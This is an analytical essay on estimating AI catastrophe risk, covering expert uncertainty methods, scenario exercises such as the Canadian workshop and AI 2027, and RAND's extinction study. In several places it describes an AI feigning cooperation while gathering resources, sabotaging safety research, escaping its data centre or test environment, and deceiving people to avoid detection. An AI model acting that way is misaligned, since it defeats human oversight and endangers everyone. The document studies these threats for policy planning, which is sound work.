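An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe unlikely but quite possible. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] claims to know almost nothing, has slightly more evidence against catastrophe than for it, and can rule out hardly anything. A minister might pay for protection after hearing from the first expert, and for research after hearing from the second.

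The same reasoning could explain some of the disagreement between the sceptics at 0.001 and the concerned group at 0.25. In Lohn's example, the sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have a Belief of 0.0005, so they would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked them the questions needed to check this.

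#### What the method leaves unsolved

The two triplets give the same probability because Lohn's formula divides the ignorance in the same proportion as the evidence. If an analyst instead divided it equally, as in the earlier calculation that gave 42% for the die, [0.25, 0.75, 0] would still give 0.25, but [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would give 0.499. Lohn's formula is also very sensitive to small changes in the evidence when ignorance is high. If the evidence against catastrophe in the second triplet fell from 0.003 to 0.001, the probability would jump from 0.25 to 0.5. This is a good reason to distrust a probability from someone who knows very little, and not to convert such a triplet into a probability.

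Combining experts' judgments is also difficult. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and what to do when the experts conflict.

| Meaning of the remainder | Treatment of conflict | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No conflict | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Count it as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 0.03 | 0.32 |
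| Certainty of no catastrophe | Remove it and rescale the rest (Dempster's rule) | 0.042 | 0.042 |

In the first row, catastrophe has support unless both experts' evidence is worthless, so the Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. In the other rows, the experts agree on catastrophe only 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 of the time and conflict 0.29 of the time. Dempster's rule divides 0.03 by the remaining 0.71, which gives about 0.04. The same two statements can produce a Belief from 3% to 32%. If the experts have read the same articles, their evidence isn't independent and the analyst needs another rule. Lohn acknowledges that no rule suits every case and that some give paradoxical results.

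He also accepts that experts would still be guessing, and that they have had less practice with these questions than with probabilities. A deeper problem is that nobody knows how many outcomes are possible for the future of AI, so it is unclear what would make 0.996 a better measure of ignorance than 0.9. Ignorance about the die is exactly a half because three of its six faces are hidden.

People also can't use high Plausibility to set priorities, because almost any event they know little about is highly plausible in this sense, including an alien landing. Lohn suggests that large figures might motivate stronger action on AI, but they would do the same for many other dangers.

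Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Experts can answer the questions about evidence in words. This simple recommendation may be the most useful part of the proposal. He reports that the researchers behind the forecasting studies now also favour giving more weight to alternatives like this.

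### Choosing between a number, a range and words

An analyst can choose the form of the answer by looking at the evidence behind it. The table starts with the most demanding form.

| Form of answer | Evidence that would justify it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, with a margin of error | Many comparable events, or a tested physical model | Frequency of asteroid impacts |
| Range | Some relevant records, and a method that others can repeat, but doubtful inputs | Losses from AI-assisted ransomware |
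| Confidence statement | Good evidence for some steps and little for others | An AI error that leads to nuclear war |
| No number | No agreement on what the possible outcomes are | Long-run effects of AI far beyond human ability |

Before using the table, the analyst has to define the event and the period, as in any risk assessment. "AI catastrophe" is too vague for any method to produce a meaningful probability.

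A point estimate needs a method that analysts can check on cases where the answer is known. They can test an asteroid model against small impacts, for example, but have nothing similar yet for a model of AI takeover.

An analyst who gives a range also needs a method for it, and should be able to explain what would have to be true for the answer to lie at either end. Murray and colleagues' cyber models allow this by using experts' high and low values for each factor. The published estimates of the probability of nuclear war, from negligible to over 80%, reflect disagreements, often about different events, so they don't form a range in this sense. An analyst should report such estimates separately, each with its definition, because their average would represent nobody's view. The same applies to the surveys of AI extinction.

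If a probability range is so wide that it includes nearly every possible answer, a confidence statement is more informative. In it, the analyst should explain which steps they understand, how well they understand them, and what evidence would change the assessment. A number can still be appropriate for a single step, such as Lohn's 85% rate for keeping up a deception, as long as nobody multiplies it by a guess about the other steps.

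Sometimes analysts dispute even the list of possible outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that this is true of frontier AI, and that probability loses much of its meaning when analysts can't list the events it would apply to. This is the most severe form of the problem with Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, which covers the scenarios analysts haven't identified.

A risk without a probability estimate should still count in the decision. *Incorporating Catastrophic Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a paper on how US agencies weigh the costs and benefits of new rules, proposes borrowing a structure from environmental impact statements. Under the long-standing rules for those statements, an agency that lacked important information had to say what was missing, why it mattered and what credible evidence there was. An official could write the same kind of account today about loss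 of control over an AI system, and a later official could check which missing information had since become available.

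## How an exploratory scenario analysis is carried out

Exploratory scenario analysis lets analysts work out what might happen and what to prepare for, even when they can't justify a probability. They start with the decision they want to inform and list the uncertainties that most affect it. They give each uncertainty a few possible values, combine the values, and discard the combinations that make no sense. From the rest they select a small, contrasting set of scenarios and write out how each would come about and what it would imply. They then test policies against all the scenarios and choose warning signs to watch for.

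Canada went through most of these steps for AI at a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a research institute. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the scenarios, which the organisers drew up in advance, and the discussions that followed.

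### The decision and the uncertainties

The workshop set out to explore how the next generation of AI could affect national security. This topic is broad, and starting from a specific decision would have made it easier to choose the uncertainties. For example, a grid operator deciding whether to keep staff who can run substations by hand needs to know how far AI might take over control rooms, while a foreign ministry preparing for treaty talks needs to know how many countries could build the most advanced systems.

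Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose three uncertainties: how fast AI capabilities grow, whether people can reliably control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier. They described five trajectories for capabilities.

| Trajectory | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Stall | Barely more capable than today |
| Plateau | Better than people at many tasks, but stuck on some key abilities |
| Fast | Much more capable, and heading for human level at everything |
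| Accelerating | At or above human level in most or all cognitive abilities |
| Exponential | Far above human level in most or all cognitive abilities |

AI at the Accelerating level is usually known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and AI at the Exponential level as superintelligence. Controllability had only two values, high and low, although real systems could fall anywhere in between. The number of leading developers had three values: many companies with similar systems, a few close rivals (such as one each in the United States and China), or a single developer too far ahead to be caught.

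The organisers mostly left out other uncertainties, such as robotics, public opinion and how quickly people adopt AI. But participants who discussed the Stall trajectory concluded that adoption would drive most of the change, even if the technology stopped improving. If discussion keeps returning to an uncertainty that isn't on the list, the analyst should consider adding it. Analysts keep the list short, though, because each addition multiplies the number of combinations. Including three levels of adoption would have tripled it.

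### Cutting 30 combinations to five

Five trajectories, two levels of control and three patterns of developers give 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain most of their reasons for cutting the number, and applying the cuts one at a time gives this count:

| Cut | Reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out Accelerating | Human-level AI would probably lead to superintelligence almost at once | 24 |
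| Merge Plateau and Fast | Nobody on a plateau could be sure it would last | 18 |
| Keep only controllable versions of the less capable systems | They are easier to control, and people adopt reliable systems more widely | 12 |
| Merge all cases of uncontrollable superintelligence | One or several would have similar results | 10 |
| Merge "many" and "few" for controllable superintelligence | Both involve competition between its owners | 9 |
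| Keep one pattern of developers each for Stall and Fast | No separate reason given | 5 |

The organisers mainly wanted extreme scenarios that governments had neglected, and they cut no combination for being impossible. They kept some scenarios they considered very unlikely. They doubt that people could control a superintelligence by 2030, but included two scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. They also use the Stall scenario as a lower bound, although they call the assumption behind it highly unrealistic.

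| Scenario | Capability in 2030 | Controllable? | Leading developers | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026 | Yes | Many | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | Mostly | Many | Accidents, arms races and gradual loss of human influence |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Yes | Two or more | War between rival owners |
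| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | Yes | One | Permanent global tyranny |
| Rogue Superintelligence | Superintelligence | No | Any number | Human extinction or disempowerment |

### Writing the scenarios and testing policies

The workshop report gives each scenario a list of assumptions and a short story set in 2030. The most useful part is the chain of causes, because officials can look for a way to break each link. This method resembles the storyline approach but doesn't rate the evidence. The chain in the Rogue Superintelligence scenario is roughly as follows, with responses taken mostly from the workshop's recommendations.

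| Step | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Reckless developers outcompete cautious ones | An international agreement on who may build such systems, and when |
| Control methods fail on the new system | Research on control, and proof that it works before anyone goes ahead |
| The system pretends to cooperate while gaining resources | Monitoring, and protection for whistleblowers |
| It tries to spread beyond its data centre | Isolate or destroy the data centre, or shut down much of the internet |
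| It builds its own factories and no longer needs people | Probably none |

Working through the responses can reveal further problems. For example, shutting down the internet would also stop many services people depend on, so a government that plans to do it needs a way to keep hospitals and food supplies running. Some participants discussed destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation. Others suggested stockpiles and backup systems that work without computers, which would also be useful in other emergencies.

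Cass-Beggs and da Mota test policies by sorting them into two groups. "No regrets" policies, such as better defences against cyberattacks, would probably help in several or all scenarios, while "necessary bets" matter mainly in one scenario. Governments would normally carry out the no-regrets policies and only prepare the necessary bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that AI could advance too suddenly for this approach, so governments may need to carry out both as soon as possible.

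Some of the bets conflict, however. The bet for AI Stall is to speed up adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while one for Precarious Precipice is to agree on international limits on adoption. A government can prepare for both but can't fully carry out both. A more thorough test would try every policy in every scenario and record its harms as well as its benefits. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), from the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls for concrete stress tests of AI policy proposals.

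### Choosing warning signs

The workshop participants didn't get as far as choosing warning signs. One asked which measures and milestones governments should track, and the recommendations call for metrics and triggers but don't specify any.

A useful warning sign must appear early enough to act on and differ between scenarios. AI's contribution to AI research seems an obvious candidate, since the two fastest trajectories depend on it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites surveys in which staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated how much AI speeds up their coding. The estimate rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, though the staff probably overestimate the effect.

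Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up coding would not be enough to tell the scenarios apart. AI also greatly speeds up engineers in Precarious Precipice, but the remaining research problems get harder and cancel out much of the gain. To distinguish this scenario from one heading for superintelligence, a government would have to track whether progress in AI capabilities is accelerating. It should also decide in advance what it will do if that happens, such as calling an emergency meeting with other governments. Otherwise officials may spend the warning period arguing about what the acceleration means.

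### More variables, or one route in detail

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a more elaborate method for its scenario set *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025). Its team listed 25 factors that could change major decisions and kept nine, trying to avoid factors that cause one another. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, which another factor already covered.

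Each of the nine was a yes-or-no statement with a fairly exact definition. "Automated AI R&D" meant that AI agents could speed up the whole research process at least threefold, and a "clear front-runner" was a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. These definitions are easier to check afterwards than "high controllability", but a developer with an eleven-month lead counts the same as one with no lead.

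Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets of values that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, rather than examining the combinations one by one. Ruling out a single pair removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. CFG ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought AI would not become a high enough security priority without that automation. Participants in the Canadian workshop would probably have disagreed, since some of them thought that the mere perception that a rival had superintelligence could lead to conflict.

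CFG also left out cases in which powerful AI models are free to download but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more for policy. This is reasonable for a set of scenarios meant to help governments prepare, but a reader who didn't know about the omission could conclude that releasing such models always leads to large-scale misuse.

The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten scenarios and wrote each one year by year. It considered assigning likelihoods but decided not to, so that readers would take every scenario seriously. Twenty experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry, commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, and in response to the comments it added an ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff.

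Other analysts follow one route at a time in more depth. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps a risk pathway for each of six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each pathway runs from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the biological weapons pathway, the hazard is an AI tool for biological design. Someone uses it to design, produce and release a dangerous agent, and a pandemic follows.

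The maps help show who has to act. For biological weapons, developers can limit what the AI tool can do, and governments can prepare to contain an outbreak. In gradual loss of control, AI takes over people's jobs until they can't afford basic necessities. Developers can do less about this, because the hazard is a capable AI system that most people want. Most of the work falls to those who manage how AI spreads through society and make sure people's needs are met.

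Chin also describes each danger along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional and whether it comes from one AI system or several interacting ones. These dimensions help identify measures that apply to many dangers. For example, checks on who is using a model could help against any deliberate misuse.

Each map shows only one scenario, so blocking one of its steps may leave other routes open. Some steps are also too vague to be useful. According to the map of geopolitical conflict, a war "could be triggered by any event", which gives an official nothing specific to watch for.

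### AI 2027: a single detailed story

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about how superintelligence might arrive. In early 2027, AI systems are close to fully automating coding, and China steals the leading American company's model. The systems then improve themselves and become superintelligent within about a year. When the company finds signs that its AI systems are sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and executives has to choose whether to keep racing or slow down. In one ending the race continues, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and, with some luck, builds AI that shares human goals.

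*AI 2027* draws on more than a dozen tabletop exercises in which participants act out the development of AGI. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, hundreds of people reviewed the text, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging.

*AI 2027* makes a stronger claim for its story than CFG or the Canadian organisers made for any of their scenarios. Its introduction, quoted in Manuel's forum post of the same name, calls the story a "best guess". Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, told the Lawfare podcast that this was the future that seemed most likely to him and his co-authors, though the real one would probably differ in many ways. He added that with unlimited time they would have described a whole range of futures. They described April 2027 as the last point "anywhere close to a robust prediction", because governments might take extreme measures after that.

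*AI 2027* is more like a forecast than an exploratory scenario, and people can check its dates and figures against real events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that real events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would take about 32 months, so the explosive year that the scenario starts in January 2027 would start in late 2027.

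The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. The 65% figure gives each category equal weight. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen are about computing power. Some predictions were close, such as annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company (OpenAI reached about $20 billion). Others were too high, such as a score of 85% on a coding test in mid-2025 (the best model scored 74.5%).

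The scenario's writers have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had slipped to late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and they shortened their timelines slightly. They also clarified that their forecasts now assume AI is developed as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown.

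Others have also been checking the scenario. FutureSearch, whose forecasters worked on the original project, expected slower progress and found the scenario far-fetched, but a year later thought many of its predictions were close to reality. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* gives each prediction one of six statuses, from "Confirmed" to "Not Yet Testable", and explains what evidence would change that status.

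The estimates of pace mostly test the story's timing, and test its plot less. Two parts of the plot already look wrong. *AI 2027* has one American company three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals, but by early 2026 the authors put the real lead at two months or less. In the story, China also combines its AI companies into a national effort in mid-2026, but the authors have seen no sign of this. The parts that matter most for catastrophe, such as the AI's goals and the committee's vote, come later and remain untested.

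### Why detail makes a story less likely

Suppose a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely, given the ones before it. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step believable can easily conclude that the whole story is likely.

Adding detail to a scenario can make people judge it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations, both in that same year. The second group gave higher probabilities, although relations could also have broken down without an invasion.

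Eli Lifland, another *AI 2027* author, describes this trade-off in the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to examine and argue with. For example, he and his co-authors committed to one particular set of goals for the AI, though they gave it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Always choosing the most likely event doesn't solve the problem. Lifland imagines that each month has a 3% chance of an extraordinary event. A writer who picks the most likely event every month will never include one, but the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The writer's uneventful story would therefore be less typical than one with at least one extraordinary event.

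A story can also be unlikely without its outcome being unlikely. If four of the ten steps are only there for illustration, the six that matter have a joint probability of 0.8⁶, about 26%, and other routes to the same outcome would add to its probability. *AI 2027* uses a biological weapon to kill people in the racing ending, but its main argument is that disaster would follow anyway once hostile AI systems were running everything. Showing that the weapon wouldn't work therefore doesn't answer that argument, and describing the weapon vividly doesn't support it.

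An analyst can reduce confusion by marking the steps on which the outcome depends and, for each of the other steps, describing at least one way the outcome could happen without it. The AI Futures Project encourages something similar by offering $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

### How a set of scenarios can mislead

A set of scenarios can also mislead people. Three of the five Canadian scenarios include superintelligence by 2030, and a careless reader might take this to mean that superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by then. The organisers chose those scenarios because they were extreme and neglected, and argue that governments should prepare even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years is only 5%.

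The same mistake can affect the choice of policies. A no-regrets policy helps in all or several scenarios, so a policy that is useful only against superintelligence could qualify by helping in the three scenarios with superintelligence. If the organisers had instead included one scenario with superintelligence and three versions of AI Stall, the same policy would have counted as a bet. Phrases such as "in most scenarios" are a sign of this mistake. Analysts can check for it by removing one scenario at a time and seeing whether the recommendations change.

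A scenario set may also omit important cases. The Canadian set has no scenario mainly about AI that is less capable than people but still hard to control, although Precarious Precipice mentions the possibility. The AI agent in an earlier example, which trips a live substation while testing its security, is a case of this kind. The omission already matters, because Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged in August 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents. Analysts can look for such gaps by trying to place real incidents in the set, and by asking someone to write a convincing scenario for a combination the analysts discarded.

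Participants find it harder to notice assumptions they all share. In the Canadian workshop, they discussed two versions of Hyperpower that differed only in which country had the superintelligence. When it was the United States, participants saw serious dangers, including nuclear war, but also debated whether the superintelligence might solve major problems. When it was China, they identified no benefits, and some said it "would mean the end of the world". Several explained that the United States was Canada's ally and shared its values. When asked what would happen if that changed, some suggested hoping to stay on good terms with the United States.

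China's political system may well justify part of the difference. But participants seem to have assumed American goodwill, when they could have treated it as one of the uncertainties. Organisers could test for this by removing the countries' names from the description, or by giving the same scenario to people from a country allied with neither.

Agreement between separate exercises can mislead for a similar reason. CFG's experts included Cass-Beggs, da Mota, Kokotajlo and Lifland, and CFG used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as one of its upper limits. If all three projects feature a race between the United States and China, this is partly because the same people advised more than one of them.

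### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

The Canadian report records participants' reactions but has no test of whether the workshop improved any decision. Several participants said that people from such different fields had never discussed these issues together before. The AI Futures Project has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times and says that many participants found it helpful. Such opinions are weak evidence that the exercises improve decisions, because people can find an exercise interesting and then make the same decisions as before.

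Better evidence comes from cases where writing a scenario exposed a weakness in a plan. *AI 2027* was meant to have an ending in which AI developers slowed down long enough to be confident that their systems were safe. Some time spent working on that ending produced no realistic way for the United States and China to allow the slowdown, so in the published ending a pause of a few months happens to be enough. This doesn't prove that a longer pause is impossible, but it shows that supporters of one would need to work out how the two countries could come to allow it.

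Experiments suggest that working with scenarios can reduce overconfidence but can also distort probability estimates. Paul Schoemaker, who studies business strategy, reported in 1993 that management students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which is useful because most people's ranges are too narrow. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), found that experts who imagined possible futures in detail then gave those futures probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who are usually better forecasters, were especially prone to this error.

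Organisers who also want probabilities should collect them before participants discuss the scenarios, and check that the figures for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to no more than 100%. To find out whether the exercise improves decisions, they could have some planning teams use scenarios and others work without them, then test every team's plan against the same surprise emergency. A government could run this test with a simulated blackout, without waiting for an AI catastrophe.

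## Testing whether a catastrophe is possible at all: RAND's extinction study

Several of the scenarios in the previous section end with AI killing everyone, or nearly everyone. Before preparing for that outcome or estimating its likelihood, an analyst can ask whether it is possible at all. This step comes between mapping futures and estimating probabilities, and it can save a lot of work. For example, if no cyberattack could physically keep a country's power off for a year, a grid operator can drop that scenario without estimating how many people would attempt it.

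*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025), asks whether AI could cause human extinction. Lathrop and Moon had also worked on the 2024 assessment by Willis and colleagues, which gave no probability for an AI catastrophe. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, and that the team doubted such figures helped policymakers. The team instead tried to work out in detail how AI could cause extinction.

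### The design of the study

The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis.

The RAND researchers counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so a disaster that ended civilisation but left a few thousand people alive would not qualify. Many people who worry about AI have a broader outcome in mind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Even if RAND had ruled out extinction, its finding would not have addressed much of what people fear.

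The team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate alteration of the climate), and asked whether an AI could use each one to kill everyone. They set aside whether an AI would try. In terms of the usual risk formula, they set threat at 1 and asked whether vulnerability was above zero.

This choice spared them from guessing what a future AI would want, which is probably the hardest part of the problem. It also makes a finding of zero vulnerability much more informative than a finding of some vulnerability. Zero vulnerability means zero risk, whatever the AI wants. With any vulnerability above zero, the analyst still knows little about the size of the risk, because a one in ten chance of success and a one in a billion chance both count as possible.

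### What the team found

| Means | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not | People are too numerous and dispersed |
| Pathogens | Possibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Geoengineering | Yes, in principle | It would need heavy industry on a large scale, and secrecy |

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer thinks some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of them. The explosions could not hit everyone directly, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland. This is the most reassuring of the three results, but it is unproven because it depends on a judgment about how bad a nuclear winter would be.

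Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. He believes a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

The calculation leaves out where the survivors would be. If they were spread evenly, a city of a million people would have a hundred left, with hardly anyone to run the water supply or treat the sick. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team's warning that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so extinction could follow even if enough people survived the first disaster. However, the figure of 800,000 survivors assumes that the disease reaches everyone, and some communities would isolate themselves in time. The researchers could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario,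 and could not rule it out.

Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The team concluded that people could, in principle, heat the Earth until nobody could live on it, and called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis." The falsification was only potential because the hypothesis was about AI, and the researchers couldn't see what AI would contribute.

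The researchers also acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill everyone. Two independent disasters that each left one person in 10,000 alive would together leave about 80 people. Real disasters would probably not be independent, since people on a remote island might well survive both. Still, finding that each method alone would leave survivors does not show that all of them together would.

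### Four capabilities

The team identified four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating with no people to maintain it

Vermeer argues that an AI without all four would fail. He also thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

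This list may be the study's most useful product, because governments can watch for the items on it and try to prevent them. If the team is right, blocking any one of the four is enough. Moon has since co-authored *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which derives three indicators of AI risk from models that ecologists use for populations and ecosystems.

*How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) describes a recent incident that is relevant to parts of the list. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The incident is evidence that AI systems can get past restrictions and break into computers they were not supposed to reach, but not that any system has the goal of human extinction or could keep its own data centre running without people.

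How unlikely the four requirements make extinction depends on whether they are independent. If they are, and each has a 10% chance of being met, the chance of all four is one in 10,000. But the last three could all result from the same general ability. An AI good enough at engineering and planning to run factories without people would probably be good at deceiving them too. If the three came together, and the ability and the objective each had a 10% chance, the chance of all four would be one in 100. An analyst can't tell from the list of requirements which figure is closer.

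The first requirement is also open to dispute. In the three scenarios, the team found that extinction was plausible only if someone intended it, because it would take a long series of deliberate actions. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) mentions a thought experiment in which an AI turns the Earth into paper clip factories. Such an AI would not be aiming for extinction, and people would die because it took the land and materials they depend on. RAND could answer that an AI that knowingly removes everyone in its way has adopted the objective of extinction, whatever its ultimate purpose. This answer preserves the requirement but makes it less reassuring, because an AI could then acquire the objective while pursuing almost any goal.

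The objective could also come from a person. ABC News reports that many AI researchers worry more about people, nations or groups using AI to destroy their enemies than about an AI deciding on its own to end humanity.

### What a search for scenarios can prove

The RAND hypothesis is a claim about every possible scenario, so one sound counterexample would refute it. Failing to find one doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because the researchers examined only three means of extinction.

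Researchers can sometimes prove a claim like this without checking every case. Physicists don't inspect each new design for a perpetual motion machine, because conservation of energy rules them all out. The team attempts a similar general argument when it points out that people are adaptable, numerous and dispersed. This is a good reason to expect that killing everyone would be hard, but it isn't a law of nature. The geoengineering scenario is an apparent exception, because being dispersed doesn't protect people if the whole planet becomes too hot.

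An unsuccessful search is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a sound extinction scenario exists. If the search would find such a scenario 90% of the time, coming back with nothing lowers the chance to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%

If the search would find a method 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 41%. A search by three people for methods that a far more capable AI might think of is probably closer to the 30% case, although nobody can measure how often such a search would succeed.

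Some people who fear extinction also find it hard to say how it would happen. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," according to ABC News. This doesn't confirm RAND's hypothesis either, because a beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to describe how. But the beginner's confidence comes from the record of other games. No such record exists for AI systems far more capable than people, so anyone who expects extinction without being able to describe it needs some other evidence.

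Because the evidence is so mixed, the apparent result also depends largely on the wording of the hypothesis, particularly the word "conclusively." The team couldn't decide whether pathogens were an extinction threat, so that case could not refute the hypothesis. If the team had instead tested the claim that AI conclusively could *not* cause extinction, the same evidence would not have established it.

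Vermeer's summary is that it would be "very hard" for AI to kill everyone. An analyst can't convert that into a probability without also knowing how well equipped the AI is to overcome the obstacles. Landing people on the Moon was very hard too, but the United States did it eight years after President Kennedy proposed it, because it had the money, the engineers and the will. An AI's chances depend on how capable it is, how much help it has and how long it can keep trying, and the RAND team did not estimate any of these.

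### An AI that takes control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, objects that the RAND team left out the route that many researchers fear most, in which an AI first takes control of society and could then take unlimited time to kill everyone. The group argues that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or one in 7,800 of the country's 9 million inhabitants, and was followed by the country's surrender.

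If an AI were already in control, several of the obstacles RAND identified would be weaker. It would have less need to hide from international monitors, and could search for isolated communities over decades. It could also make people maintain its power stations and data centres until machines could do the work. Failure would matter less too, because the AI could keep trying. With a 1% chance of success each year, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding within a century.

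A defender of the study can reply that the team deliberately limited its scope to whether particular methods could kill everyone. Taking control of a country doesn't increase the number of warheads in the world or make their fallout deadlier.

This reply defends the finding about today's nuclear arsenals but not the hypothesis, which covers every scenario anyone can describe, including the one the critics have described. It also doesn't justify telling the public that killing everyone would be very hard for AI in general, because the study supports that statement only for three methods, used by an AI that doesn't already control society.

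The critics have shown that extinction would be much easier after an AI takeover, but they assume that an AI could take control. Rotterdam is a poor guide to how easily that might happen. German troops had already overrun much of the Netherlands, Germany had an army to occupy the rest, and the Dutch could expect most of their people to survive a surrender. An AI would need some equivalent of that army, or enough influence over people to do without one. The critics suggest that it could manipulate what people believe or hire them with stolen money, but they concede that this is speculative.

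The group also objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. Any list of scenarios is open to this objection, so adding a fourth method would not resolve it. A stronger test would be whether an AI could ever meet the conditions that every method must meet, such as reaching people who have isolated themselves. RAND's four capabilities are a step in that direction, but the team derived them from the three scenarios, so they may not apply to an AI that takes control first.

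### How the press turned "possible" into "unlikely"

Vermeer wrote that extinction would be "very hard—though not completely out of the realm of possibility." The headline of ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* says AI "probably won't kill us all", and the article attributes to Vermeer the view that extinction is "highly unlikely". The Sociable opens by calling extinction "currently unlikely". Both outlets turned his statement about difficulty into one about probability, which the team had not estimated.

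The ConsumerAffairs summary also ranks the dangers, describing nuclear war and climate change as unlikely routes to extinction and pandemics as a bigger threat. But the only scenario that the team called a true extinction threat was geoengineering, which works by changing the climate. The article mentions this danger only further down, so someone who read just the summary would get the order wrong. The article also puts quotation marks around sentences that differ from Vermeer's published text, including a simplified version of the hypothesis, so readers can't rely on it for the exact claim.

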